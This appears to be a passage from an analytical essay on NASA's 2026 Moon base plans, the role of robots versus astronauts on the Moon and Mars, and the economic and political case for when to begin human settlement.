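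A presidential order of December 2025 set targets of a crewed Moon landing by 2028 and the start of an outpost by 2030. Later targets are for crews to visit every six months by 2032 and live there permanently by 2036. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives 2032 for a permanent presence, but in the March plan, 2032 is only when the phase leading to a permanent presence begins.

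The $30 billion budget averages $2.7 billion a year. At Rees's estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion per Artemis launch, sending two crews a year would cost $4 billion to $8 billion, so the budget can hardly include their flights on the current rocket. NASA plans to start using cheaper commercial vehicles after the fifth Artemis mission.

In August 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he wanted to keep spacewalks to a strict minimum because of the "extreme dangers" of the lunar surface. Robots would do most of the building, and astronauts would go outside only for very high-value work (Lausson, *Les sorties d'astronautes sur la Lune seront limitées*, 2026). This was a change of emphasis from April, when NASA's guide listed extra spacewalk time as one of the benefits of a lunar habitat.

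The aim is sensible, but it relies on much better robots. The guide's goals for phase one include unloading and handling 10 kilograms of cargo, preparing a site, and connecting and disconnecting cables by remote control. Controllers on Earth would run many of the machines, so those machines would need little autonomy. By comparison, NASA says designing and building the International Space Station took 160 spacewalks, 37 shuttle flights and more than $100 billion.

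Isaacman's policy also weakens one reason for having a crew. If astronauts mostly stay indoors and supervise robots, people on Earth could do much of that work with a 2.6-second delay. The crew would still be useful when a robot got stuck, and NASA would learn how people cope with living on the Moon, though that knowledge matters mainly for sending more people.

Isaacman gave an update on the crewed flights on 23 October. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports that Artemis III will practise docking in Earth orbit in the summer of 2027 with landers from both SpaceX and Blue Origin, and that the first landing is still due in 2028. The first moonwalkers will wear a simpler suit than the one being developed for longer outings. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) adds that NASA won't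 choose a lander until tests make one the obvious choice. That seems wise, because either company could be late and Artemis has already missed its original landing date of 2024.

The robotic flights are behind too. Payload's *Isaacman Plans Monthly Uncrewed Lunar Landings In 2027* (2026) reports a goal of one landing a month in 2027. In November, Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) listed only four commercial landers for that year after Griffin-1, the next in line. Griffin-1 may also have slipped. Its maker was still promising a launch in late 2026, but a NASA official's slides gave January 2027 as the earliest date, according to sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026). Even if all five land, most of the other 16 landings in phase one would have to take place in 2028 to meet the March schedule. With the extension to the end of 2029, NASA would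 have two years for them.

Failed landings will matter more as the base grows, because the average delivery would rise from about 190 kilograms in phase one to 5,400 kilograms in phase three. If half the landings still failed in phase three, NASA would lose about 75 tonnes of equipment, some of which a crew might be waiting for. *Staffing the moon base* (Howell, 2026) describes a simulation of base crews in which the worst case combined a crew of four, a one-month window for resupply and a harsh environment. NASA could therefore require a reliable run of cargo landings before leaving anyone there permanently.

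### People in orbit, robots below

A crew orbiting Mars could control robots on the surface almost without delay. From Phobos, a small moon about 6,000 kilometres above the planet, a signal would take 0.04 seconds to go down and back, compared with at least six minutes from Earth. Astronauts have already tried this kind of remote control. In 2019 Luca Parmitano, aboard the International Space Station, steered a rover in a Dutch hangar and used its arm to pick up rocks.

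The crew would not need a lander, a habitat on the ground or a rocket to leave Mars, which would save a lot of money. They would still need a ship, with food and air for the whole journey. They would also receive more radiation, because the planet's bulk and atmosphere would not shield them. At the rates Curiosity measured, an 860-day mission spent entirely in space would give each of them about 1,580 millisieverts, compared with 982 for a mission that spent 500 of those days on the surface. Sheltering in a crater on Phobos might reduce the dose, but the crew would be nearly weightless throughout.

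The best reason for this policy is to keep human microbes away from any Martian life while scientists look for it. The policy offers much less on the Moon, where the signal delay from Earth is short, so pausing Gateway did little to reduce NASA's ability to control robots there.

This policy requires less of AI than sending machines alone, but AI could make it obsolete sooner than it would the other crewed policies. The crew would be there to make quick judgements, and if they took 15 years to prepare and reach Mars, robots might be able to make those judgements themselves by then. An agency could test this cheaply before building the ship. It could give two teams the same robot on Earth, with one team controlling it live and the other relying on its onboard AI and communicating with it on a 25-minute delay, and measure how much more the first team achieved.

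### When to start

Waiting saves money if machines turn out to make settlement pointless, and wastes time if they don't. To see how these balance, suppose that a settlement would be worth 100 if people are needed and would cost 40. If p is the chance that machines make it pointless, starting now is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 40

which is positive only if p is below 60 per cent.

Some of the spending might be useful either way. Machines would also need power stations, landing pads and diggers, though not spacesuits or kitchens. If half of the 40 would serve machines just as well, then 20 is not wasted when they take over, and starting now is worth

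100 × (1 − p) − 40 + 20p = 60 − 80p

which is positive as long as p is below 75 per cent.

Both thresholds compare starting now with never starting. A government can also wait until it is clear whether people are needed and build only if they are, or it can build the shared half now and decide on the rest later. Suppose waiting lowers the settlement's value by 10 because it comes later, and building the shared half first lowers it by 5.

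| Chance that machines make settlement pointless | Start everything now | Build the shared half first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 30% | 36 | 38.5 | 35 |
| 60% | 12 | 22 | 20 |

Starting everything now is the best choice only if p is below 20 per cent. Above that, the shared half should come first, although starting everything now is still better than doing nothing until p reaches 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but doing the shared work first should still be better whenever it delays settlers only slightly. The delay would probably be slight, since robots have to prepare the site anyway.

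AI could also make settlement cheaper. If robots halved the cost from 40 to 20, waiting would save 20 and lose only 10, so even someone certain that people will be needed should wait. But the robots won't get better at building on the Moon unless somebody tests them there.

People may disagree about timing because they disagree about what settlement is for. Someone who wants scientific data might put p at 80 per cent, while someone who wants to live on Mars should put it near zero.

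NASA's first phase resembles building the shared half first, because it costs a third of the total and sends mostly robots. But NASA and its partners are developing the crew landers and spacesuits at the same time, because politicians have set the agency a deadline.

### Why people may keep flying anyway

Prestige makes waiting much less attractive. In March Isaacman described the return to the Moon as a "great-power competition" that the United States might win or lose by months. If coming second is worth nothing, so is waiting, and starting now is again the best choice unless the chance that machines will make it pointless exceeds 60 or 75 per cent. Robots cannot win this race, because both countries are trying to land astronauts.

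American law also favours crews. A 2010 act made a permanent human presence beyond low Earth orbit the long-term goal of NASA's human spaceflight, and Congress wrote the rocket that Artemis uses into law. The Planetary Society's *The consensus problem* puts the spending since then at more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, and says it is still unclear what astronauts will do on the Moon. Congress did, however, ignore a request for $1 billion to send people to Mars quickly. A NASA administrator would need Congress's agreement to send only machines. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, Isaacman said he was committed to following the law, and that a "sustained human presence" means a continuous or regularly recurring one.

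International law is more neutral. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement that 66 countries had signed by May 2026, provide for safety zones around operations on the Moon. A robotic mine could have such a zone as easily as a crewed base could.

Agreements with other countries make crews harder to drop. Japan is supplying a pressurised rover and Italy is supplying habitats, which would be of little use without people inside. In return for the rover, the United States agreed in 2024 to land two Japanese astronauts on the Moon. Cancelling the crews would break that promise to an ally, even if robots could do all the science.

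Most voters seem less committed than their governments. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in 2023, only 12 per cent said sending astronauts to the Moon should be a top priority for NASA, and 11 per cent said the same of Mars. Sixty per cent gave top priority to watching for dangerous asteroids, which needs no crew. But few people base their vote on space policy, while companies with contracts and politicians with space centres in their districts care about it a lot. Weak public support may therefore be enough to keep a programme going, though perhaps not after a fatal accident or a deep budget cut.

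The space station shows that a human presence can outlast some of the arguments for it. In March 2026 its programme manager, Dana Weigel, said that nobody was making compelling products in orbit, that there was little demand from tourists, and that no other government wanted to pay for long stays on an American station. The station still hosts a lot of research, but NASA responded to the lack of customers by proposing a new government-owned module, partly to avoid any gap in the American presence in orbit.

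Isaacman's own reasons for sending people to the Moon would also hold if robots improved. In his *Moon Base Announcement Speech* (2026), he named technology, science, adventure, inspiration and learning the skills for wherever people go next. Machines might take over the science and much of the technology, but learning skills for the next destination assumes that people will keep travelling into space.

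Rivalry did not keep Apollo flying once the United States had won, and it could fade again after the next landing. But this time the United States and China both say they want a lasting base. As long as one of them keeps astronauts on the Moon, the other will find it hard to withdraw its own, however good the robots are.
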